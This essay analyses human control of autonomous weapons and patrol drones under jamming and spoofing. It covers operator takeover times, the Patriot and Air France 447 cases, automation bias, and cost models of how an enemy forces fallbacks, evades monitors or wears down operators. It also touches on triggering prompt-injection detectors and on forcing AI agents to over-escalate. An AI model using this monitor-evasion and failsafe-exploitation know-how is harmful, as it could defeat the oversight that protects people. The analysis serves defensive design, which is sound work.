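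Terminal guidance is also risky if it runs too long, because the operator can no longer call off the attack. A truck moving at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres during a ten-second dive, but in five minutes it could travel 4.5 kilometres and park outside a school. Limiting the time between the operator's last contact and impact would keep much of the benefit of terminal guidance while reducing the chance that the scene has changed.

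### Is judgement before launch enough?

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, makes the strongest argument for letting some jammed weapons choose their own targets, which is that people can exercise judgement before launch. His Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023. He expects US forces to need such weapons in the Indo-Pacific, where they may have to fight without reliable communications.

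Horowitz imagines a missile in an air battle where communications don't work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then uses a vision algorithm to find an aircraft. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz argues that existing radar-guided missiles work the same way, except that their seekers are less advanced. He rejects "meaningful human control" as a standard because many precision weapons already in service would fail it.

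Human Rights Watch (2023) takes nearly the opposite view. It wants states to ban weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. It also objects that the 2023 directive deleted several references to "control". A Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgement. Human Rights Watch replies that control includes both the judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. By that standard, a commander who can't recall a jammed drone has lost control of it, even though they exercised judgement when they authorised its patrol.

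Horowitz is right that launching a weapon can be a real human decision even when nobody can reverse it. But the missile in his example flies only briefly, into a battle its operator knows about. A patrol drone may lose contact an hour after launch, when the road it is watching looks quite different. Horowitz also describes the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, whose operator switches on the automatic mode after seeing more incoming threats than a person can handle. If a drone becomes autonomous whenever it loses its link, the enemy can choose when that happens by cutting the link.

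A commander could narrow the difference by approving the jammed mode in advance for one area, one period and one kind of target. Scharre notes that the 2023 directive already rules out autonomous weapons with no limits on time and geography. But spoofing could defeat the area limit.

The surroundings probably matter most. Horowitz thinks that autonomous weapons are easier to justify against ships and aircraft than against individual people, and he expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight because it would meet many kinds of targets. The patrol drone's road is more like the tank's battlefield than the open sea, so the drone should hold fire when it loses contact, except possibly in the last few seconds of an attack on a target the operator has already picked.

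### The fortiss proposal

Sofia and colleagues, German researchers at fortiss, propose a general rule for when nobody is in contact with the system. The system should continuously assess its own state, including its computing power, energy, bandwidth and confidence. When it detects a gap in human control, it should switch to a fallback that its designers specified beforehand. The fallback has firm limits, is cautious by default and returns control to the operator as soon as the link or the system's confidence recovers. The system should be able to abort a mission by itself, but people should still make decisions about lethal force.

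For the patrol drone, this could mean locking the munition, loitering for up to 10 minutes and then flying home. Because the behaviour is fixed before the flight, commanders and lawyers can examine it, and troops near the road can learn what the drone will do, although the enemy can too.

The operator can regain control immediately without removing the waiting times described above. The operator should be able to give the drone a restrictive order, such as to break off or come home, as soon as an authenticated link exists. The system can restore the drone's own permissions later, once the link has been steady for a while. Without authentication, an enemy could jam the real operator and then take the operator's place.

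A classifier's confidence is a less reliable signal than a working link. The classifier can be very confident about an image that an enemy has altered to fool it, so a rise in confidence may mean only that the attack is working. If low confidence caused the drone to lock its munition, high confidence alone shouldn't unlock it.

The cautious choice also depends on the weapon. Holding fire is cautious for the patrol drone but not for a ship's defensive gun. Sofia and colleagues leave these choices to designers. They offer the proposal as a direction for engineering and did not test the fallback in a jammed weapon.

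A drone that regains its link may also receive outdated approvals. Sofia and colleagues note that jamming or terrain can cut a military link for anything from seconds to hours, and they recommend networks that store messages and deliver them when a connection reappears. An operator might approve a strike just before the link fails, and the approval might reach the drone 20 minutes later, when a different truck is on the road. Sofia and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to keep a deadline attached to a message that passes between normal and delayed delivery. Until someone solves it, a drone that regains its link should discard every approval from before the break and ask the operator again.

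## Can people take over in time?

Most automated responses eventually pass a decision to a person. A drone keeps its munition locked until an operator releases it, or command software sends a doubtful case to a senior officer. Even with a working link, that person needs time, and may have had nothing to do for the past hour. People can also fail when they have enough time, because they misunderstand what is happening. This happened to the crew of an American missile battery, who had about a minute before they shot down an allied aircraft in 2003, and to the pilots of an Air France airliner, who had more than four minutes before it hit the sea in 2009.

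### What a takeover requires

The operator has to notice the alarm, understand the situation, decide what to do and do it. The takeover works only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(available).

Suppose the patrol drone's operator needs 5 seconds to notice an alarm, 25 to understand it, 10 to decide and 5 to send a command. In those 45 seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 900 metres. A louder alarm shortens the first step, and better controls shorten the last. Understanding is harder to speed up, because an operator who has been idle has to work out where the drone is, what it was doing and which of its instruments still work.

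Research on self-driving cars gives a rough idea of the times involved. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when there was no emergency. A designer has to plan for the slow end of that range. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people clips of traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the scene. People placed the other cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A drone operator who has to judge whether a satellite position is false probably needs longer than these people, who were looking at an ordinary road.

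### Twenty drones and one operator

One operator often watches several drones. Let N be the number of drones, s the time each decision takes and T the average time between alerts from one drone. The work would fully occupy

N × s / T

operators. Twenty drones that each raise an alert every ten minutes, at 45 seconds per decision, need 20 × 45 / 600 = 1.5 operators. Two people could cover that if each were busy 75% of the time, but this leaves little slack. In a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, in which people redirected simulated missiles in flight, performance dropped when they were busy more than about 70% of the time. Three operators would be safer.

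An average also hides what happens in an attack. If a spoofer triggers all 20 drones at once, one operator finishes the last case after 15 minutes, by which time that drone has flown 18 kilometres. Meanwhile, the ordinary alerts keep arriving at two a minute:

| Operators | Last of the 20 cases decided | Backlog cleared if ordinary alerts continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | Never |
| 2 | 7.5 minutes | About 30 minutes |
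| 3 | 5.25 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| 10 | 1.5 minutes | Just under 2 minutes |

Armies are unlikely to keep ten operators on standby for a rare emergency. Lowering the false-alarm rate reduces routine work but doesn't help when 20 alarms are genuine. Asking the operator fewer questions helps more. If all 20 drones lock their munitions automatically and only the three that were about to attack need a decision, one operator can finish in two and a quarter minutes. The software could also group the 20 alerts into a single question about whether the area is under spoofing attack. This would be even faster, but one wrong answer would affect every drone.

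### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation shifts tasks between a person and a machine as conditions change. The software takes over some work when the operator has too much to do and hands some back when the operator has too little.

The case for handing work back to people comes from experiments on complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people carry out two simulated flying tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught 82%. People who had only the engines to monitor caught nearly all of the missed faults. In a 1996 follow-up, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave the engine task back to people for ten minutes in the middle of a session. They later caught more of the faults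 the system missed than people who never got the task back.

Other experiments tested the opposite shift, from people to software. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) asked people to supervise several simulated air and ground vehicles while watching for changes on a display. One group had an automatic target recogniser all the time. Another got it only when the software detected that they had started to miss changes. Both groups did better than people without the recogniser, and the second group noticed more changes and reported a lower workload than the first. Wilson and Russell (2007) estimated operators' workload from physiological signals such as brain activity, and found that help given when the workload was high improved performance more than help given at random times.

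These results support adaptive automation for ordinary overload, but an attack creates a conflict that the experiments didn't include. The overloaded operator needs the AI to do more, even though a classifier that an enemy is fooling should do less. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose adjusting autonomy to the mission, with deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. An attack often combines high risk with little time, and they don't settle which should take priority. A reasonable compromise is for software to take over unrelated work, such as route planning and routine messages, so the operator has time for the target images.

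### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. Nobody had attacked the Patriot's software, but the case shows how hard it can be for a person to catch a machine's error with only a minute's warning.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The system sent a friend-or-foe signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

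Several earlier decisions had made the mistake likely:

- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and was so broad that a Tornado descending to land fitted it.
- The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew didn't know about. A second, unencrypted identification code might have helped, but the battery had not loaded it.
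- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay and couldn't see the wider air picture.
- Training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had time to take over from the system, but little information to justify overruling it. US Central Command's investigation, reported in DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), put more weight on the aircraft's faulty transponder.

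The Army then tried to restore human control by ordering launchers to standby, so that they couldn't fire until a person took a deliberate step. Eleven days after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Hawley describes this second shooting in *Patriot Wars* (2017), and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, retells the account in a paper on human control. The system had identified a target, and the tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement, ordered the launchers back to ready. The order was meant only to prepare the launchers, but once they were ready, the system fired automatically. Hawley writes that the director either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

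The standby order was sensible, but reversing it was dangerous because one command both prepared the launchers and restored the system's permission to fire. A later news report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, says that a military investigation traced the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. That may be accurate, but with the same controls, another crew could make the same mistake. A safer design would keep automatic firing off when the launchers return to ready, until someone switches it on separately. Similarly, an order for the patrol drone to resume its patrol shouldn't also unlock its munition.

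The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that the Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but fitted the 2003 Iraq war poorly. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. Patriots had millions of chances to detect a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. All nine engagements were successes or probable successes, but the board still recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

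### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, describes an automatic handover that went wrong.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, and the captain had just left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. As designed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the protection that normally stops a pilot from stalling the aircraft. The two co-pilots had no warning before they had to fly without that protection or reliable speed readings.

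The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to set a known pitch angle and engine power. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but this pilot mostly kept pulling it up. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the crew no longer understood what the aircraft was doing. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and didn't identify the stall either.

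The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data the warning depended on, so it stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the measured speed rose and the warning started again, so the action seemed to bring the problem back. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

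The BEA pointed to the crew's surprise and to their lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely, so the handover didn't make a crash inevitable. But it gave the pilots a very demanding task at the moment they least understood the situation. Jamming or spoofing could cause a similar handover on a drone. The drone should first fly steadily without the suspect sensor, for example by using the barometer to hold its height and the gyroscopes to hold its attitude. It should also show the operator which reading failed and which protections no longer work. This gives the operator time to understand the problem before taking control.

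### Do people trust AI advice too much or too little?

The Patriot crew trusted a machine that was wrong. Such over-reliance is also called automation bias. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, can be just as deadly in missile defence. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) analysed hazards in AI for missile defence and counted operators' distrust as one way the whole system could fail.

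The largest relevant experiment is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. The participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Still, the result is a reason to worry that short training courses could give operators just enough knowledge to trust the AI too much.

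There is less evidence from soldiers. Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at two American war colleges and reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023 that they could support adopting AI-enabled weapons without trusting them. The survey measured attitudes, and officers may behave differently under pressure. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call reported that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds checking a target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the reporting and said that analysts had to check targets independently. Annett and Giordano and Americans for Responsible Innovation argue in their 2026 papers that speed and automation weaken human judgement, but neither paper reports a new experiment.

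An operator's trust in the AI should also depend on whether the AI is under attack. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) reports a comparison by John Murray, a retired American general. A tank gunner who identified 80% of vehicles correctly on flash cards could count as ready for battle, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. At those rates, a gunner who overruled the algorithm whenever they disagreed would usually be wrong.

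Now suppose an enemy alters a share q of the images, and the algorithm gets only 20% of the altered ones right. Its overall accuracy is

0.988 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q,

which falls below the gunner's 80% once q exceeds about 24%. (This assumes that the alterations don't fool the gunner.) So the same habit of trust is right in the morning and wrong in the afternoon, if the attack starts at noon. Operators can't adjust unless something tells them that conditions have changed. Just Security notes that they may struggle to recognise unreliable outputs, particularly as AI works faster and on a larger scale. An alarm from an independent monitor could help, because it gives operators a reason for doubt that doesn't come from the classifier.

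### Is human oversight a formality at machine speed?

The war in Iran raised this question in Washington in 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026). On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), with five witnesses from human rights groups, policy institutes and a university. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

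One of the witnesses came from Human Rights Watch, which wants a halt until there are rules. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to immediately stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions and to disclose AI's role in their armed forces' use of force.

Some who favour faster systems agree that quick human approval is often not a real check. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, argues that a reviewer who can't check the AI's work adds delay without adding safety. It compares such reviewers to Microsoft's "digital escorts", Americans who entered code changes into US government systems for engineers in China, often without understanding the changes. It concludes that armed forces should either slow or narrow the task until reviewers can check the work, or admit that the system is autonomous and design the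 controls accordingly.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive it, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The group describes five seconds as a floor, near the lower limit of useful judgement, and cites the traffic experiment by Lu and colleagues among its evidence. The Patriot case, its main historical example, supports the proposal less than it seems to. The group says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds to decide about the Tornado, but the British inquiry put the time at about a minute, and the crew still made the wrong decision. A five-second minimum could stop the most mechanical approvals, but it wouldn't give the crew an air picture they lacked. The exemption for defensive systems would probably also cover the Patriot.

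The alternative is for people to make most of the judgements before the attack, as Horowitz argued for jammed weapons. In the Small Wars Journal article, the retired general Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, imagine a commander who authorises a system to attack armoured vehicles for one hour. The commander sets the area, the rules of engagement, the required confidence and the conditions for aborting. Wesley and Poynton argue that this can involve more judgement than a click by someone who has been awake for 18 hours. They want the strictest human review for systems that operate in populated areas or select people as targets.

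Setting limits in advance is more practical than reviewing each case when an attack triggers many alarms at once, since one operator can't give 20 cases proper attention in a minute. But people can set bad limits too. The Patriot's description of an anti-radiation missile was set beforehand and was too broad, and the crew followed it. A confidence threshold gives little protection from an evasion attack that makes the classifier give wrong answers with high confidence. And operators who are called only for rare decisions may lose the skills they need for them, so they need regular practice with false alarms and failed sensors.

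Limits set in advance work best when the system can safely wait for a person, as the patrol drone can with its munition locked. The crew operating a ship's defensive gun has to decide beforehand what evidence of a cyber-attack would make them switch off automatic fire.

Network defence is often easier because people can undo many of its actions, but defenders have less and less time to act. The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker on which the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to its first observed use in an attack fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If software isolates a suspect office computer at once, an analyst can examine the evidence ten minutes later and reconnect it. Automatically isolating a computer that guides aircraft or controls a weapon would be dangerous, because people could die if it were offline for ten minutes.

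## How can an enemy exploit the automatic response?

Software that automatically isolates a suspect computer protects the rest of the network, but it also lets an attacker take that computer offline without breaking into it, just by making it look compromised. Drones and weapons have the same problem. In a forced fallback, an enemy who knows how a drone responds to an attack can stage that attack to trigger the response.

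### When does forcing a fallback pay?

Let q be the chance that the enemy's interference sets off the response, G the enemy's gain from the fallback, and c the cost of the attempt. Forcing the fallback is worthwhile when

q × G > c.

Suppose the patrol drone flies home whenever its monitor detects interference with satellite navigation. The enemy wants to move a column across the road unseen, which it values at 100 units. Its jammer triggers the response nine times in ten. The enemy puts the downside of using the jammer at 20 units, mostly because artillery can locate a strong radio source and fire at it. The expected gain is 0.9 × 100 = 90 units, far more than 20, so the enemy jams. Jamming would stop being worthwhile only if sending the drone home were worth less than 20/0.9, or about 22 units, to the enemy.

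G should count only the losses that the response causes. Here the radio link still works, so the operator would have seen the column if the drone had stayed. If the enemy jams the radio instead, the operator loses the video whether the drone stays or flies home, so G should count only the extra loss from flying home.

These numbers are invented, and a designer will rarely know the real ones. But triggering the fallback often takes little effort. According to the Associated Press, a 2011 report, apparently from the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, warned that even an unsophisticated adversary could easily build small satellite navigation jammers that work over a limited area. Near a front line, the enemy may already be jamming to protect its own troops. Triggering the fallback then takes no extra effort, so any gain makes it worthwhile.

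The enemy can also shoot at the drone. If shooting would bring a net gain of 10 units, a designer who has reduced the net gain of forcing a fallback from 70 to 5 doesn't need to reduce it further, because the enemy will now choose to shoot.

A better monitor can raise q. The best prompt-injection detectors catch nearly every injection in some page formats, so an enemy who wants to trigger a detector could do so almost every time. If a headquarters responds by dropping the AI summaries and reading every report by hand, the enemy can use up hours of staff time with a few messages.

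*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a system that protects AI agents used to schedule machine maintenance. The system passes suspicious cases to a person. An attacker who can't change an agent's decision may still force it to keep asking for help, which stops it doing useful work. The paper treats this as a separate goal for an attacker.

Research on the Simplex architecture has mostly treated monitor errors as random. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on AI control of radio networks, reviews a model that uses measured rates for the monitor's missed detections and false alarms. An enemy's interference does not follow those rates. The paper found no earlier work on deliberately corrupting the monitor's inputs in this architecture.

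### Experiments on drones and a ground vehicle

Much of the counter-drone industry already relies on forcing drones into their fallback behavior. *Counter-Drone Systems* (Holland Michel, 2019) listed 537 products, of which 362 could stop a drone, and 259 of those used jamming. A drone that loses its radio link usually descends or flies home, and one that loses satellite navigation usually hovers, lands or flies home. The jammer doesn't damage the drone, and depends on the failsafe that the manufacturer installed. The list covers products on sale in 2019 and gives no success rates.

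Behzadan (2017), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks*, warned that the way a drone handles faults gives an enemy another way to attack it. A drone that hovers when jammed is easier to destroy or capture because it stays in one place. Some military drones might be built to destroy themselves if captured, and an enemy could trigger this by making the drone's sensors falsely indicate a capture. Behzadan was listing open problems and did not test either attack.

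In *Tractor Beam*, Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) tested an attack of this kind. They steered four popular consumer drones by exploiting how the drones' failsafe modes handled bad satellite signals. In field experiments and simulations, the drones flew in the direction the researchers chose, with an error of less than 3 degrees for the most accurate drone and less than 20 for the least. Over a kilometre, those errors would put the drones up to about 50 and 340 metres off course. The researchers intended the method for defence, as a way to lead a drone carrying explosives away from an airport, because it would still be dangerous if it hovered there.

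The results of the 2019 experiments may not apply to newer drones. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) tested a later model from DJI, which made two of the four drones tested in 2019, and concluded that DJI had fixed the weakness. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, by Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues, describes the difficulties of fully controlling a drone by spoofing alone without crashing it. The 2019 experiments therefore show that an attacker can exploit a failsafe, but they are little evidence of how many military drones have such a flaw today.

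The most relevant military test is more recent. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, attacked a deployed tactical ground vehicle that was running its normal self-driving software. They had planted malware in its lidar beforehand, in a closed test environment and with the manufacturer's help. When they activated the malware from outside, it caused three different outcomes:

- The lidar stopped sending data, and the vehicle made an emergency stop.
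- The vehicle detected people who weren't there, tried to avoid them, and eventually aborted its mission.
- The vehicle failed to detect a traffic barrel in its path and hit it.

The first two were forced fallbacks, in which the vehicle did roughly what its designers would want if a sensor failed or people blocked the road. The emergency stop looked like an ordinary fault, so a crew might have sent for a mechanic instead of looking for an enemy. In the collision, the false data looked valid and did not trigger a response. The vehicle's cameras worked normally throughout but did not prevent any of this.

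Each outcome comes from a single supervised demonstration. A real enemy would also have to get the malware into the sensor, which could make c very high for one vehicle. But Hallyburton and Pajic note that one compromised software image could reach a whole production run, which would spread c over many vehicles.

An enemy can also disable or evade the safety filter so that no response begins. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (Erba, Castellanos and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this against leading anomaly detectors for drones.

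### Did Iran force down an American drone in 2011?

In late 2011, an American RQ-170 stealth drone on a CIA mission came down near Kashmar in Iran. Iran showed it on television, apparently almost intact. The two countries disagree about whether Iran caused the loss.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* gives one account of the drone's capture, from an unnamed Iranian engineer. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications to force it into autopilot, then sent false satellite signals so that it landed in Iran as though it were at its base in Afghanistan. He blamed the damage to the drone's underside on the few metres' difference in altitude between the two places. If he is right, Iran deliberately triggered the automatic fallback on a secret military aircraft.

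An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the drone had malfunctioned and that "the Iranians had nothing to do with it". According to Dawn, Loren Thompson, a defence analyst and consultant to the drone's manufacturer, said that the RQ-170's software would fly it back to base if it lost its link, and US officials suspected a malfunction because it hadn't returned. The Los Angeles Times' *Drone that crashed in Iran may give away U.S. secrets* reported that John Bumgarner of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a research institute, also said a jammed drone should have a failsafe to take it home.

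Both versions depend on the drone's failsafe, a programme for returning home. In the engineer's account, the drone ended up in Iran while following this programme, whereas the American officials assumed that the programme would have brought it back safely. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because a drone that relies on satellite navigation to get home could follow false signals to the wrong place.

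Experts disagreed about whether Iran could have produced convincing signals. Ted Beneigh, an expert on unmanned aircraft, told the Associated Press that this was "highly unlikely" because the drone would have used military signals with classified codes. Some American engineers also objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by its internal sensors. But Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told The Christian Science Monitor that even modern military receivers were very susceptible to manipulation, although redirecting a drone would not be easy.

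The Iran Times reported that a later CIA review blamed an American technical problem, but that investigators could not reproduce the malfunction. The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute, and each government had a reason to prefer its own version. Some technical papers omit this doubt. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents the jamming and spoofing as established fact.

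### Wearing down the operators

A slower attack targets the operators. The enemy repeatedly sets off the alarm without following up. Eventually the operators raise the alarm threshold or switch off the automatic response, and the enemy then launches the real attack.

False alarms lead people to switch detectors off or make them less sensitive, even when no enemy causes them. Arunkumar and colleagues say that operators switch off systems that monitor the condition of machines because of nuisance alarms. Holland Michel warns that an oversensitive drone detector can produce so many false alarms that it becomes unusable. Noh and colleagues point out that drones get many false spoofing alarms among tall buildings, so a designer who wants them to finish their missions has to make the trigger less sensitive, which lets some real spoofing go undetected.

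These examples all involve ordinary errors, not an enemy wearing down operators on purpose. But an enemy who can cause alarms at will should be able to get the same result.

Operators can fall for this even if they keep careful records. Suppose they estimate the chance that the next alarm means a real attack with a standard formula,

(s + 1) / (n + 2),

where n is the number of past alarms and s is how many came with a real attack. With no record, the estimate is 50%. After 19 alarms with no attack, it is 1/21, or about 4.8%. That is just below the 5% at which the patrol drone locks its munition, so operators who followed the threshold rule exactly would now leave it unlocked. Their mistake is to treat the alarms as a random sample, when the enemy decided which ones to follow up.

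If each feint costs the enemy f, the whole campaign is worthwhile when

q × G > c + n × f,

where q is now the chance that the operators have given up and the real attack works. With the earlier values, 19 feints at 2 units each bring the total cost to 58, which is less than the expected gain of 90. At 4 units each, the total is 96 and the campaign no longer pays. The defender can raise f by treating each feint as a chance to find and destroy the jammer.

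Recording alarms accurately also helps. If the monitor reports jamming and the enemy was jamming, the alarm was correct, even if no attack followed. Operators who log such alarms as false learn to ignore a monitor that works.

Reducing accidental alarms makes operators more willing to act on the remaining ones. Arunkumar and colleagues let the operator choose what share of normal readings the system may escalate to a person. On one set of jet-engine data, a monitor calibrated on individual readings escalated 14% of normal readings when the target was 5%, partly because a rejected reading doesn't update the engine's history, so the next readings look wrong too. When they calibrated the monitor on whole engine histories instead, it escalated 2.7% across all the data. The operator's chosen limit applies only to accidental alarms in conditions like those in the calibration data, so an enemy can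 still cause more alarms.

### Which countermeasures make the attack unprofitable?

The table applies five countermeasures to the patrol drone, again with invented values. The last column is the enemy's net gain, q × G − c.

| What the drone does | q | G | c | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies home when it detects interference | 0.9 | 100 | 20 | 70 |
| Flies home only if a second, independent check also fails | 0.27 | 100 | 35 | −8 |
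| Stays on patrol using its internal sensors | 0.9 | 15 | 20 | −6.5 |
| Picks at random between two fallbacks | 0.9 | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| Flies home at most once a day, then stays on patrol | 0.9 | 100, then 15 | 20 | 70, then −6.5 |
| Flies home as before, but accepts only authenticated commands | 0.9 | 100 | 20 | 70 |

The second check has to provide independent evidence of whether the drone can still do its job. A second jamming detector would not do this, because the jamming is real and both detectors would report it. A camera that recognises landmarks could, and the drone would fly home only if the camera could not locate it either. If the enemy can defeat the camera 30% of the time, at an extra cost of 15 units, q falls to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and forcing the fallback is no longer worthwhile.

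The best evidence for independent checks comes from civilian systems. In tests by Arunkumar and colleagues, one attack aimed to get healthy engines replaced early, which resembles forcing a drone to leave a patrol. A monitor compared each prediction with the engine's history, since an engine's remaining life can't increase and can't fall faster than the engine runs. This cut the share of healthy-engine readings on which the attacker could succeed from 53% to about 5%.

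Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied the opposite attack, in which the enemy tries to get a safety check to approve something dangerous. In a simulated electricity grid, a check that used the same data as the AI agent proposing the action approved 95% of unsafe requests during a stealthy attack. Adding data from separate meters that the attacker couldn't alter reduced this to 3.1%. But the improved check also rejected 22% of safe requests, all of them close to the safety limit, and attacks designed to beat it got 20% of unsafe requests through.

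For the drone, the main drawback is the delay while the camera confirms a problem. A real attack that affects only one sensor might also never trigger the drastic response. It therefore makes sense to require the camera check before flying home, but not before locking the munition.

An enemy can also exploit missing data. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) tested a central monitor that checked whether a team of four surveillance craft was breaking its mission rules. The monitor found all three violations when communications worked. Across the tests with message loss and jamming, it wrongly reported three times that no rules were being broken. Jamming can hide a problem if the monitor treats silence as safe, or force a fallback if it treats silence as an attack. Other designs in the paper can return "unknown" instead, and the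 patrol drone could then lock its munition and continue filming.

**A fallback can keep most of the mission's value.** If the drone stays on patrol and keeps sending video, the enemy gains little from triggering the response. The 15 units in the table account for less accurate positions as the internal sensors drift. This countermeasure also limits the damage when the enemy is already jamming and needs no extra resources to trigger the response, reducing the enemy's gain from 90 units to 13.5.

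The war in Ukraine provides some practical support. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that Russian forces had deployed more jammers against the Ukrainian drones attacking their supply trucks, but that jammers work only on drones that need a radio link. Many of the Ukrainian drones could find and home in on targets by themselves. The report gives no success rate, and a drone that keeps attacking without its operator has the risks described earlier.

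*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that simulated vehicles completed more journeys when their monitor took the rest of the mission into account than when it checked only immediate safety. The faults were random, so the result is weak evidence of how such a monitor would perform against an enemy who picks the worst moment to attack.

Staying on patrol is also dangerous for the drone, because it drains the battery and keeps the drone within reach of an enemy that has just targeted it. Staying requires better sensors as well. If an intruder controls the drone's software, the drone should not stay at all.

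Choosing at random between two fallbacks, such as flying home and circling over the road, can make a drone harder to exploit. The enemy can exploit the flight home only if it has a column ready to move, and the circling only if it has an air-defence team in position. If it can prepare for only one, the random choice cuts G from 100 to 50, which still leaves the enemy a net gain of 25. Random choice is useful only when each fallback has a different weakness. If staying on patrol is better in every case, the drone should always do that.

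Random behaviour also causes problems for friendly forces. Troops near the road can't know whether the drone is still watching it, and testers have to approve every fallback it might choose. During a real attack, the drone will sometimes choose the worse fallback. An enemy who sees it choose a fallback they didn't want can try again a few minutes later.

Limiting how often an automatic response can trigger stops the enemy from exploiting it repeatedly. If a drone patrolling a road may fly home only once a day because of suspected interference, the enemy can drive it away once and then has to try something else. But the enemy can also use up the limit on purpose, with a feint in the morning, so that the drone cannot fly home during a real attack in the afternoon. Limits therefore suit responses that disrupt the mission, such as abandoning a patrol. The munition lock should have no limit, because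 a drone that stopped locking its munitions after its third alarm would be most dangerous when the enemy is most active.

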